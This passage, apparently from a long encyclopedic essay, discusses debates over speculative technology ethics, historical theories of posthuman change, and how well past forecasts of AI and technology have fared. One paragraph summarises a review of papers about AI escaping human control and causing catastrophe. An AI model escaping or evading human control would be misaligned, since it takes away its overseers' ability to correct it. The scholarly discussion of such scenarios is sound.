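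She relied on ordinary cost–benefit reasoning, in which a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves preparation even if it is very unlikely. She therefore also criticised John Weckert and James Moor, two ethicists of technology who proposed considering only "credible" threats, because their rule would exclude some risks that a cost–benefit analysis would include. Nordmann had also complained that speculation makes remote futures look probable and raises unintelligible questions. She thought these complaints did not make a compelling case, and doubted that the second problem existed.

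The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, supports her argument about guidance. People can most easily steer a technology while it is new, but that is also when they know least about what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* contrasts nanoethics with bioethics, whose founders in the 1960s studied long-established medical practices. Nanoethicists who waited for that much knowledge might have arrived too late to influence anything.

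An invented example shows what Roache's reasoning can imply. Suppose a foundation can pay for only one of two projects. The first would make an existing brain implant safer and save 1,000 lives. The second would study how to prevent a disaster with self-replicating machines that would kill all 8 billion people alive, and would reduce the chance of that disaster by a thousandth. If the chance of disaster without the project is p, the second project would save an average of p × 0.001 × 8 billion lives.

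| Chance of disaster (p) | Lives saved on average by the second project |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 |

At the highest of these probabilities, the second project is eight times as good as the first, and at the lowest it is less than a hundredth as good. Nobody can say which row is right, because there are no past assembler disasters from which to calculate a base rate. An expert who says one in a thousand cannot show that a colleague who says one in a million is wrong. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) asks whether we should speak of risk at all, in the usual sense of probability times impact, when the probabilities are "sheer unknowns".

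The assumed benefit of the second project is just as uncertain. Research done decades before anyone knows how the machines would work might achieve almost nothing. If it reduced the danger by one part in a million, the disaster would need a probability of 1 in 8 for the two projects to be equally good.

Roache is therefore right that a low probability is not enough to dismiss a forecast. But the foundation cannot use her advice to do the most good to decide what to fund, because that would require the number that nobody has. Nordmann and Rip's point about opportunity costs also still holds, since money spent on the second project is not available for the first.

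### Checking a vision before judging it

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, proposed in 2010 that philosophers find out more about p, as an alternative to both sides. He accepted that much of nanoethics was speculative, but he wanted philosophers to continue it under the name of exploratory philosophy and stop treating it as applied ethics. His *Explorative Nanophilosophy Applied Ethics* argues that ethical judgements about new technology depend on assumptions about the future, so someone has to examine first how well founded those assumptions are.

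For assemblers, this would mean separating the forecast into its component claims. The claim that molecular machines are physically possible has good support, because cells contain them, but there is much less support for the claim that engineers could build a general-purpose version. Whether cheap manufacturing would bring global abundance also depends on who owned the machines, which chemists cannot predict. An ethicist could then explain which conclusions depend on which claim.

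A piece from the Oxford Martin School separates theory from practice using an imaginary pill that is completely safe and cures tiredness. We can learn about professional duties by asking whether a surgeon must take it, but the answer can't determine what a college of surgeons should recommend about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and affects people differently. The more someone has to invent about a technology, the more their conclusions should stay theoretical.

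Nordmann attacks speculation, but like Grunwald he recommends assessing how credible a technological vision is. According to the physicist Richard Jones's blog post *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann called for a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, and for a committee of historians and statisticians to examine Kurzweil's thesis about exponential growth. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's proposal in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would be able to do. Expert review can expose a weak forecast, but this one left p almost as uncertain as before.

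*Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña 2022), published in *NanoEthics*, responds to Nordmann's later argument that responsible innovation does not require anticipation at all. Nordmann feared that talk about the future makes one outcome look fixed, blinds people to the present and gives them an illusion of control. Urueña replies that Nordmann had in mind only attempts to know what will happen. People also imagine futures to plan for a goal, to explore several possibilities, or to question a vision's assumptions and whose interests it serves. Urueña thinks this last use remedies the faults Nordmann found. This seems right, although a scenario written to provoke questions can still appear in a newspaper as a prediction.

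### What became of the assembler

As of December 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The best-known objections to the idea came from the chemist Richard Smalley, who argued that a machine could not control enough atoms at once, and that the atoms would stick to its "fingers". Drexler replied that enzymes build molecules without any fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler had promised. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would not require free-roaming machines that copy themselves, which made grey goo a less central worry. *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza* (Umbrello, 2019) describes a field that began in speculation and whose researchers have since moved away from it.

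The forecast has not strictly failed, because the 20 to 50 years that Nordmann quoted in 2007 run from 2027 to 2057. Still, nearly two decades without an assembler are some evidence against the earlier dates, and the people who prepared for global abundance have so far had no use for their preparations.

This outcome does not show that Nordmann's reasoning was sound, because it can be reasonable to prepare for something that never happens. Testing his method also requires looking at a forecast that fared better, and his article contains one. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann treated this as another case of taking something seriously merely because nobody could rule it out, and called the prospect "incredible".

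Less than twenty years later, the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) that AI was on a path towards human-like breadth and that some of its abilities were already clearly superhuman. Someone who followed Nordmann in 2007 would have saved time by ignoring assemblers but would also have fallen behind on AI. His analysis correctly identifies a missing step in both arguments, but it gives no way to tell which one would later gain the evidence it lacked.

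### "If and then" in the debate about AI

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply the objection to AI, citing Nordmann's "foreshortening of the conditional" when they discuss scenarios in which AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. Many calculated probabilities or dates, but almost none considered the chips, money, institutions and politics on which AI development depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible paths that policymakers must prioritize.

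Their review shows that many of these papers argue badly, which removes some of the support for the forecasts but is not evidence that AI will stay under control. They drew their sample from two databases, searched in September 2024, and acknowledge that such databases do not cover every scientific view in the field.

Lazar defends anticipation only within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures we can understand reasonably well from present AI and institutions. He asks ethicists to consider what dangers and opportunities would follow if plausible extensions of current systems gained some new ability, without predicting how everything will turn out. As an early success of this approach, he cites researchers' warnings that machine-learning systems would discriminate against minorities. Developers and others responded, and the harm has so far been smaller than the warnings might have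 led people to fear. We cannot observe what would have happened without the warnings, but the example fits Roache's view that waiting has disadvantages.

Lazar also thinks AI differs from nanotechnology because developers can build ethical constraints into an AI system, whereas ethicists could advise on whether nanotechnology research should go ahead but could do little to shape the results. He considers even AI capable of transforming every sector of society foreseeable, though he accepts that experts disagree. Nordmann's own standard also gives some support to ethical work on AGI. He said that critics should examine the visions behind research that people are already funding, and AI companies now raise money to build AGI.

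Critics now often apply the argument from scarce attention to AI, and some have other reasons as well for giving speculative AI risks low priority. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* responds to them. Lazar objects that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that only evidence can settle whether concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

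*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment.

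Nordmann, however, was worried about what philosophers, funders and governments work on, and reading five headlines is a poor model of that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't* looked for such effects in 2023, after warnings of extinction had become prominent. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the camp that worries about extinction. The post found little sign of the effects in funding. For example, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against present harms, $0.57 million over five years in 2021, and later $1.33 million over three years. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.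 But at Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to human extinction, and only one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness.

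## Posthumanity as a break with all earlier history

Caplan described enhancement as the next step in a tradition that began with farming and clothes, and Nordmann replied that remaking people would be something new. The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon bases his account of the present age on this kind of newness in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019). Historians usually explain new things by showing how they grew out of old ones. Simon argues that this method fails for a posthuman future, because posthuman beings would not be a later form of the people history is about.

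### Humanity as the subject of history

Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, starts from the historian Reinhart Koselleck's finding that the German word *Geschichte* came to mean history as a whole, rather than many separate histories, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Simon reasons that if each separate history had a central character, history as a whole needed one too, and that philosophers gave that role to humanity.

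Kant wrote in 1784 that people's capacity for reason could develop fully only in the species, never in an individual. Condorcet saw no limit to human improvement except the lifetime of the planet. Hegel traced a growing awareness of freedom, from societies that thought only one person was free, to Greece and Rome, which thought some were, to Christian Europe, which understood that everyone is. Marx and Engels put class struggle at the centre, but their story also ended with humanity united. In all these accounts, humanity passes through stages but remains itself, fulfilling a potential it had from the beginning.

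From the 1970s, feminist and postcolonial critics objected that this supposedly universal humanity was really Western and male. They broke the large story into smaller ones, each of which still had a lasting subject. Simon thinks that posthumanity creates a deeper difficulty, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A historical narrative usually holds together because its central subject stays the same while its condition changes.
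2. The central subject of history as a whole is humanity.
3. A posthuman being, in Simon's sense, "is no longer or never has been human".
4. No subject therefore lasts through the change from humans to posthumans, so no single coherent narrative can cover both.

He calls a change of this kind "unprecedented". When a child grows up, her condition changes. If she moves out and a stranger moves in, the house has a new occupant, and how the child grew up does not explain the stranger.

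Transhumanists usually see this differently. Bostrom, for instance, presents their movement as growing out of the Enlightenment. Simon replies that their own aims contradict this. In *The Transhumanist FAQ* of 2003, Bostrom defined transhumanism both as a movement to improve the human condition and as the study of technologies that will let us "overcome fundamental human limitations". In a blog post, Simon describes the difference as one between the betterment "of" the human condition and something better "than" it. This argument relies heavily on two phrases. A person can consider ageing a fundamental limitation, want to overcome it, and still expect to be human afterwards.

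Simon says that historians who treat transhumanism as an old hope in a new form are "domesticating" the new. Max Weber did this when he derived capitalism from the Protestant work ethic, and the religious histories of technology by Noble and Geraci fit the same pattern. In *History Begins in the Future*, Simon (2018) gives an example from climate change. Scientists have proposed the term "Anthropocene" for the age in which humans became a geological force, and historians have debated whether it began 250 years ago with the steam engine, several thousand years ago with farming, or 11,000 years ago with hunters who drove animals extinct. Simon doubts it would have helped delegates to the 2015 UN climate conference to learn that humans had lived in the Anthropocene for 11,000 years. He may be right that the oldest date makes the problem seem less urgent, but that isn't evidence against the date.

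### What Simon leaves open

Simon's argument requires only that many people in Western societies find posthuman futures credible. He does not forecast such a future. He writes that whether any of these changes will happen does not matter for his argument, and that "unprecedented" describes how people now perceive them. As evidence, he cites films such as *Her*, the public debate that followed Elon Musk's praise for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a laboratory experiment with three small robots. The experimenters told the robots that each had received one of five pills, two of which would make a robot unable to speak, and then muted two of the robots. Asked which pill it had received, each robot tried to say that it didn't know. The third robot heard its own voice and worked out that it had not received a silencing pill.

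These examples show that the idea of intelligent machines is familiar. They are weaker evidence that this idea now shapes how Western societies think about change in general, and Simon accepts that campaigns for equality still rely on the older idea of gradual development.

Neither forecasters nor critics can therefore cite Simon as evidence about whether posthumans are coming. The historical record is still relevant to that question, because humans would do all the work that led to the first posthuman, with budgets, laboratories and rivals of the kind historians already study. The falling cost of mapping a neuron, for example, bears on when someone might copy a brain, whatever the copy turns out to be like. At most, a break would stop us from using human history to predict what posthumans would do next, which Vinge had already called unknowable.

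Whether posthumanity would break with earlier history depends partly on how posthumans come about. A machine that engineers build from scratch has never been human. But if Moravec is right about identity, his patient, whose brain a surgeon replaces layer by layer, remains the same person throughout, and her history continues. Simon's fourth step, that no subject lasts through the change, does not account for such a case.

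Historians can also choose a broader subject. A history of transport can cover horses and cars, even though a car is not a more developed horse, and a history of intelligence could cover people and machines. Simon calls such accounts legitimate, but also "safe and easy", because they distract us from what is new. This concession weakens his conclusion considerably, because if historians can tell a story that includes posthumans, the dispute is about whether that story is the most useful one.

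Simon wants to keep historical thinking in a new form, which he calls history as a "disrupted singular", a series of breaks in which one subject displaces another. But a series of unprecedented changes provides precedents for the next one. Simon accepts this because he thinks we cannot make sense of anything unconnected to what we already know. Once there are precedents, however, people can count them and measure the gaps between them, as Hanson did with his growth modes, which reopens the argument about what they imply for the future.

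Riebeling (2021) calls the 2019 book groundbreaking in the review *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, but says that it raises questions about politics, continuity and rupture that theorists of history must take up. One of Simon's examples shows why the politics is difficult. Protesters in South Africa and Oxford demanded the removal of statues of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes. In Simon's reading, they meant that "we" are not the people who put the statues up. He warns elsewhere in the book that such thinking can encourage Western societies to believe that other people committed the wrongs of the past and that the matter is closed. But a protester might want a statue removed because the university that honoured Rhodes is still the same institution, and that demand depends on continuity with the past.

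### Three liberal futures

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier finds more continuity in transhumanist thought than Simon does. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she studied mainly American writings from the 1960s onward about nanotechnology, artificial superintelligence and cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them). She identifies three conceptions of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and argues that transhumanists expect the transition to involve both continuity and radical change.

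The three futures rest on different liberal ideas about what drives history. One is that individuals should have unlimited freedom to remake themselves with technology, which suits the name "Promethean". Another is that markets organise knowledge without anyone directing them, which suits "spontaneous". A third is that people's interests can be added up rationally over the long term, which seems to belong with "scalar". These ideas partly conflict, because someone who trusts the market to find the best future sees little need for a planner to calculate it.

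Cryonics shows how continuity and rupture can go together. A customer may expect to wake in a world she would hardly recognise, but she pays because she hopes to be the one who wakes. If the revived being were a new subject with no past, as Simon's argument requires, she would not get the survival she paid for.

Taillandier explains these ideas by the postwar crisis of liberalism and liberals' attempts to give it a new future. Her account is historicist in the sense that it explains ideas by their setting. It counts against the view that forecasters of posthumanity have left modern political thought behind, but, like other arguments from origins, it doesn't count against the forecasts themselves. Taillandier agrees with Simon more than the contrast suggests, since she describes transhumanists as trying to think about unprecedented change. But she shows that they did so in several conflicting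 ways, whereas Simon says his theory leaves such variety aside.

### A singularity that began with steam

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a bolder case for continuity. He wrote that the singularity had already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. As he described it, technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, daily life changed beyond recognition, old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information and treated people with indifference.

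In May 2026, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell presented a revised version. They still date the start of the singularity to the Industrial Revolution, but they now describe AI as a further stage of the same process. Like markets and bureaucracies, large language models condense more information than any person could handle. Every such summary leaves something out, and the omission can make some people richer and others poorer. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over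 AI.

This comparison answers part of Simon's argument. People who lived through industrialisation had no precedent for it, yet historians have explained it. But the factory owners, the workers and the historians were all human. The comparison works for AI only if people remain the ones who act, so it depends heavily on Farrell and Shalizi's view that language models are social tools and not agents in the making. If AI systems came to pursue aims of their own, which markets do not have, they would be much closer to the new subject that Simon describes, and the history of markets would be a poor guide to them.

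The dates are also a problem, because Shalizi first ended the singularity in 1918 and now extends it to the present. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's idea, divides it into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and a stage from 1870 to 2010 that set the pattern for the future. With such flexible limits, any invention can be counted as part of the process, so calling AI its latest stage does not show how large that stage will be. The earlier stages changed almost everyone's work and home life. They also surprised anyone who relied on past trends, as Roodman's test of his growth model showed for 1820. Someone who accepts that one singularity has happened has less reason to dismiss a second as impossible.

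### Popper's argument

Popper reached a conclusion about the future that is as sweeping as Simon's, but he did not need a new subject to reach it. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. There Popper says that his earlier arguments had shown historicism, the belief in laws of history that allow prediction, to be a poor method, but had not refuted it. He then offers a refutation:

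1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.

Popper concludes that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction. His argument depends mostly on step 2, which he defends on the grounds that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper also worked out a formal proof, published in 1982, that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results.

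Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. A professor can truthfully tell a class that nobody knows the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition of future knowledge does not show that anything is left to discover.

The objection is sound but only slightly weakens Popper's argument. Past discoveries surprised people so often that we can safely expect more surprises, and the Mises Wire writer expects them too. The objection also shows that the argument is less purely logical than Popper claimed. Step 1 and the expectation of further discoveries both generalise from the past, so anyone who uses the argument has to rely on history to some extent.

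### Contents, rates and possibilities

Popper's argument rules out describing a discovery in full before anyone has made it, but vaguer forecasts are possible. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

A forecaster can also predict a rate without predicting any particular discovery. Suppose a laboratory solves problems independently of one another and at a constant underlying rate, averaging ten a year. A forecaster who could not solve any of the problems can still say that next year's total will be between 4 and 16, and she will be right about 96 per cent of the time. Her forecast depends on the rate staying constant. A new instrument could double it, or the laboratory could run out of easy problems, and she may have no way of foreseeing either. Popper's argument is therefore compatible with Kurzweil forecasting the price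 of computation without knowing which technology will follow the present one. But it gives him no assurance that engineers will find that technology in time.

Popper also objected to calling such a trend a law. Farnam Street quotes his remark that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar will not help us to predict that it will turn into a butterfly. An entomologist can predict it because she has seen other caterpillars, but nobody has watched another civilisation go through an industrial revolution and seen what came next. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's claim to a law of history, but it matters less for a forecast about one technology, which can be compared with many earlier ones.

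Popper's argument does not apply to claims about what is possible. Someone who says that machines could surpass human intelligence has not predicted that anyone will find out how to build them. The argument does apply to claims of inevitability, such as the one Vinge based on competition, because competition gives companies a reason to search for the necessary discoveries but cannot guarantee that they will find them.

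Popper said that his conclusion applied only to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, and that economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under certain conditions. Davidson asks a conditional question of this kind, about what would happen to economic growth if AI could do the work of people.

It is not always clear whom the argument is aimed at. In *Historical Laws* (1959), a reviewer of Popper's book complained of often having to stop and ask "against what is he really arguing?" The same question arises when critics use Popper against forecasts of AI. Perone takes some care over his target in *The same old historicism, now on AI*. He says he is criticising only the scientific status that futurists claim for the predictions of Kurzweil and others, not the predictions themselves. This is a fair complaint about Kurzweil, who says he has found a law, but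 it does not apply to Bostrom's 2009 essay, which called a posthuman future only probable.

### The same limits for sceptics

A sceptic who says that machines will never do something is also predicting the growth of knowledge, since the claim is that nobody will ever discover how to make them do it. Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict most of AI's effects, but they hold that no plausible AI descended from present systems can replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise. Part of their reason, that officials often have to choose between goals with no common measure, does not depend on future discoveries. The Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s, had to balance stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help, and no discovery will reveal how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. But officials make such choices without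 knowing this either. Whether an AI could make them as well as officials do depends partly on what engineers learn, about which Farrell and Shalizi face the same uncertainty as Kurzweil.

Sceptics sometimes argue more modestly that posthumanity is unlikely because nothing like it has ever happened. Laplace's rule of succession can put a number on this. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Our species is about 300,000 years old, which makes 30,000 decades without posthumans, so the chance for the next decade is about 1 in 30,000. But decades in which nobody could have built a thinking machine hardly seem like trials. If we count only the eight or so since the first electronic computers, the chance is about 1 in 10, though eight trials are very few. The lack of a precedent can therefore give almost any answer, depending on when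 we start counting. If posthumanity is as unprecedented as Simon says, it has no reference class, so no base rate can make it likely or unlikely.

A sceptic can avoid this result by treating past technologies as fallible evidence rather than proof, but Kurzweil's trends then count as fallible evidence too. It would be inconsistent to demand a certainty from him that no forecast can have, while assuming that AI will follow the course of earlier inventions because all of them followed it.

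Forecasters can also learn how fallible they are by checking how their past predictions turned out. A reader who replied to Perone had spent years making five-year predictions for the research firm Gartner, and reported that audits found about 82 per cent of a five-person information-security team's predictions to be correct. That figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, and five years is a much shorter period than most forecasts of posthumanity cover.

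## Twentieth-century forecasts scored decades later

Many twentieth-century forecasts named a date that has now passed, so anyone can check the objection that futurists have always been wrong. Critics often cite the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither had happened by 1968.

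### Simon and Newell's ten years

Both have happened since. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. In November 2026 Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In 1996 an earlier program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Someone who considers that theorem important would date Simon and Newell's success thirty years earlier.

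Chess took 39 years instead of the predicted ten, and the theorem took 38 or 68. Both forecasts were right about what computers could do but badly wrong about when, and a company that had planned around the dates would have lost its money. Anyone who decided in 1968 that computers would never manage either task made a more lasting mistake.

Simon and Newell made two other predictions for the same decade. The first was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Whether this has happened depends on which critics judge the music. The second was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Most psychologists chose not to work that way, though they could have.

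*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern across many old predictions. Its author has the impression that futurists judged what would become feasible far better than educated opinion did, but often expected it too soon and showed little ability to foresee social consequences or which inventions would sell. A commenter gives the example of airships, which people did eventually build and fly, but which never captured cities or sank navies as some writers had expected. The post includes no count, and its author says a systematic survey would be welcome.

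### What Dreyfus got right

Sceptics' predictions can be scored too. In the case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine a forecast by experts and a criticism by an outsider, and find that the outsider did better.

In 1955 the organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, among them Claude Shannon, proposed that ten researchers could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The organisers were experts who had built computers and programs. They divided the problem into parts and knew about many of the difficulties. Their estimate was wrong by decades, although Armstrong and colleagues think it would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time.

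Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off. His reasons were that human language is full of ambiguity, that people depend on context to understand it, and that they recognise objects by processes they are unaware of. He described a cycle in which early successes lead to lofty claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

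Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized from the programs of 1965 to all digital computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that researchers could do nothing directly to build intelligent machines, and that they would eventually have to consider non-digital ones. By 2014 digital computers had beaten the best human chess players and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. Claude, which people instruct in ordinary language, also runs on digital computers. Dreyfus's account of why the early programs would stall still looks good, partly because current systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. He later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judge him by his 1965 text.

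His criticism also affected the field itself. The philosopher of technology Don Ihde, in Metanexus' *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?*, credits him with helping to persuade robot designers that intelligent behaviour depends on a body moving through its surroundings. Designers began to build simpler machines that react as insects do, without a central "brain" that plans every movement.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

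A few famous cases cannot show how good forecasters are in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

Forecasters' dates commonly differed by fifty years, and experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected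 death.

These results are a strong reason not to trust any single date, because the dates are so scattered that very few can be right. They are not evidence that human-level AI will never arrive. People who say every year that something is twenty years away will be wrong until twenty years before it happens, when they will be right by luck.

Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor results to the nature of the task. Experts tend to do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but people forecasting the first human-level AI can do neither. The difficulty also depends on whether building it requires only "grind", meaning hard work and money, or new insights as well. Managers can estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but it is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala cited the Riemann hypothesis, noting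 that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. The proof came fourteen years later, with the help of a kind of AI that did not exist when they wrote.

### A think tank and three novelists

Forecasts of technology in general have done better than dates for human-level AI. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright, a specialist in technology planning, reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, compared with fewer than 50 per cent in the other fields. "Very likely" was therefore a fair description of the computing and communications forecasts but far too confident for the rest. Forecasters could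 extrapolate steady trends in computing, which gives some support to the narrower version of Kurzweil's law.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people forecast when it is not their profession. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not for their accuracy. Arb ignored their fiction and searched 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction. Its contractors scored hundreds of predictions, and Arb offered readers $5 for each score they persuaded it to change. Karnofsky used only predictions about events at least thirty years away.

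Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including many that were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke had a similar rate, though Karnofsky found his successes less impressive. Heinlein got about 35 per cent right, and some of his successes were easy, such as predicting that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky judged the overall record to be "fine". He concluded that if novelists could do this well with casual guesses, more careful forecasts of advanced AI are worth taking seriously.

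The programmer Dan Luu thinks this reading is much too generous. Arb had sorted the predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left out the middle group, but Luu argues that near misses should count as misses. Luu also rejects some of the predictions Arb counted as right, because they predicted nothing. For example, Arb gave credit for a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Even with stricter scoring, Luu accepts that the three novelists did significantly better than the professional futurists Luu scored.

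### Kurzweil's scores, from 94 to 7 per cent

Scorers disagree most about Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In early 2010 he wrote that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and that another 13 would come true within a few years, together 94 per cent. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), a longer assessment, followed that October, and his supporters often quote a score of 127 out of 147, or 86 per cent. By contrast, The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong.

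Kurzweil got his high scores partly by interpreting his predictions generously. The science journalist John Rennie gives examples in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil had predicted that people would use displays built into their glasses, and he counted this as correct because a few such displays existed. He also insisted that three-dimensional chips were already common, but a 2008 market survey had projected that even by 2015 they would make up only about a quarter of the market for memory chips and 6 per cent of the market for other chips.

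Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer worked through the list in a random order, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The score depends on how one counts their 531 judgements, of which 146 were "true", 82 "weakly true", 73 "weakly false", 172 "false" and 58 "unclassifiable".

| Way of counting the same judgements | Score |
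|---|---|
| "True" as a share of all judgements | 27% |
| "True" and "weakly true" as a share of all judgements | 43% |
| "True" and "weakly true", leaving out the unclassifiable | 48% |

Armstrong and colleagues give the middle figure as 42 per cent because they add percentages they have already rounded. They call the figure impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but say that Kurzweil's much higher score for himself casts doubt on how well he learns from his mistakes.

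Kurzweil did much worse over twenty years. Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half were strongly wrong. About 12 per cent of the volunteers' judgements were "true". Luu objects that the volunteers chose which statements to skip, so a total of their judgements does not give the share of predictions that came true. When Luu averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 counted as true and 32 as clearly false. However, a few harsh raters can pull down an average. If we instead use each statement's most common rating and exclude volunteers who skipped many statements, 14 count as true.

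Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with notable successes. Luu scored a separate list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and counted 4 of the 59 as correct, or 7 per cent. Most of that list concerns 2019, so the longer forecasting period explains some of the gap between 7 per cent and Kurzweil's 86 per cent. Most of the rest comes from different rules about wording and partial credit, as two of the predictions for 2009 show.

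In one prediction, reproduced by Rad Geek People's Daily, Kurzweil wrote that "cables are disappearing" and that devices such as microphones and displays communicate with the computer wirelessly. In an earlier test of ten predictions, Armstrong called this one weakly true because wireless devices had become more common, although his own office was full of cables. Luu marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. The two scorers agree about the facts but disagree about whether "disappearing" describes a trend that has begun or one that is nearly complete, and Kurzweil did not say which he meant.

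The other prediction was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer explains in the discussion of *assessing kurzweil the results* that the list split this into two statements, and that the volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A forecast of a transformation that had not happened therefore scored 50 per cent, but would have scored zero as a single prediction.

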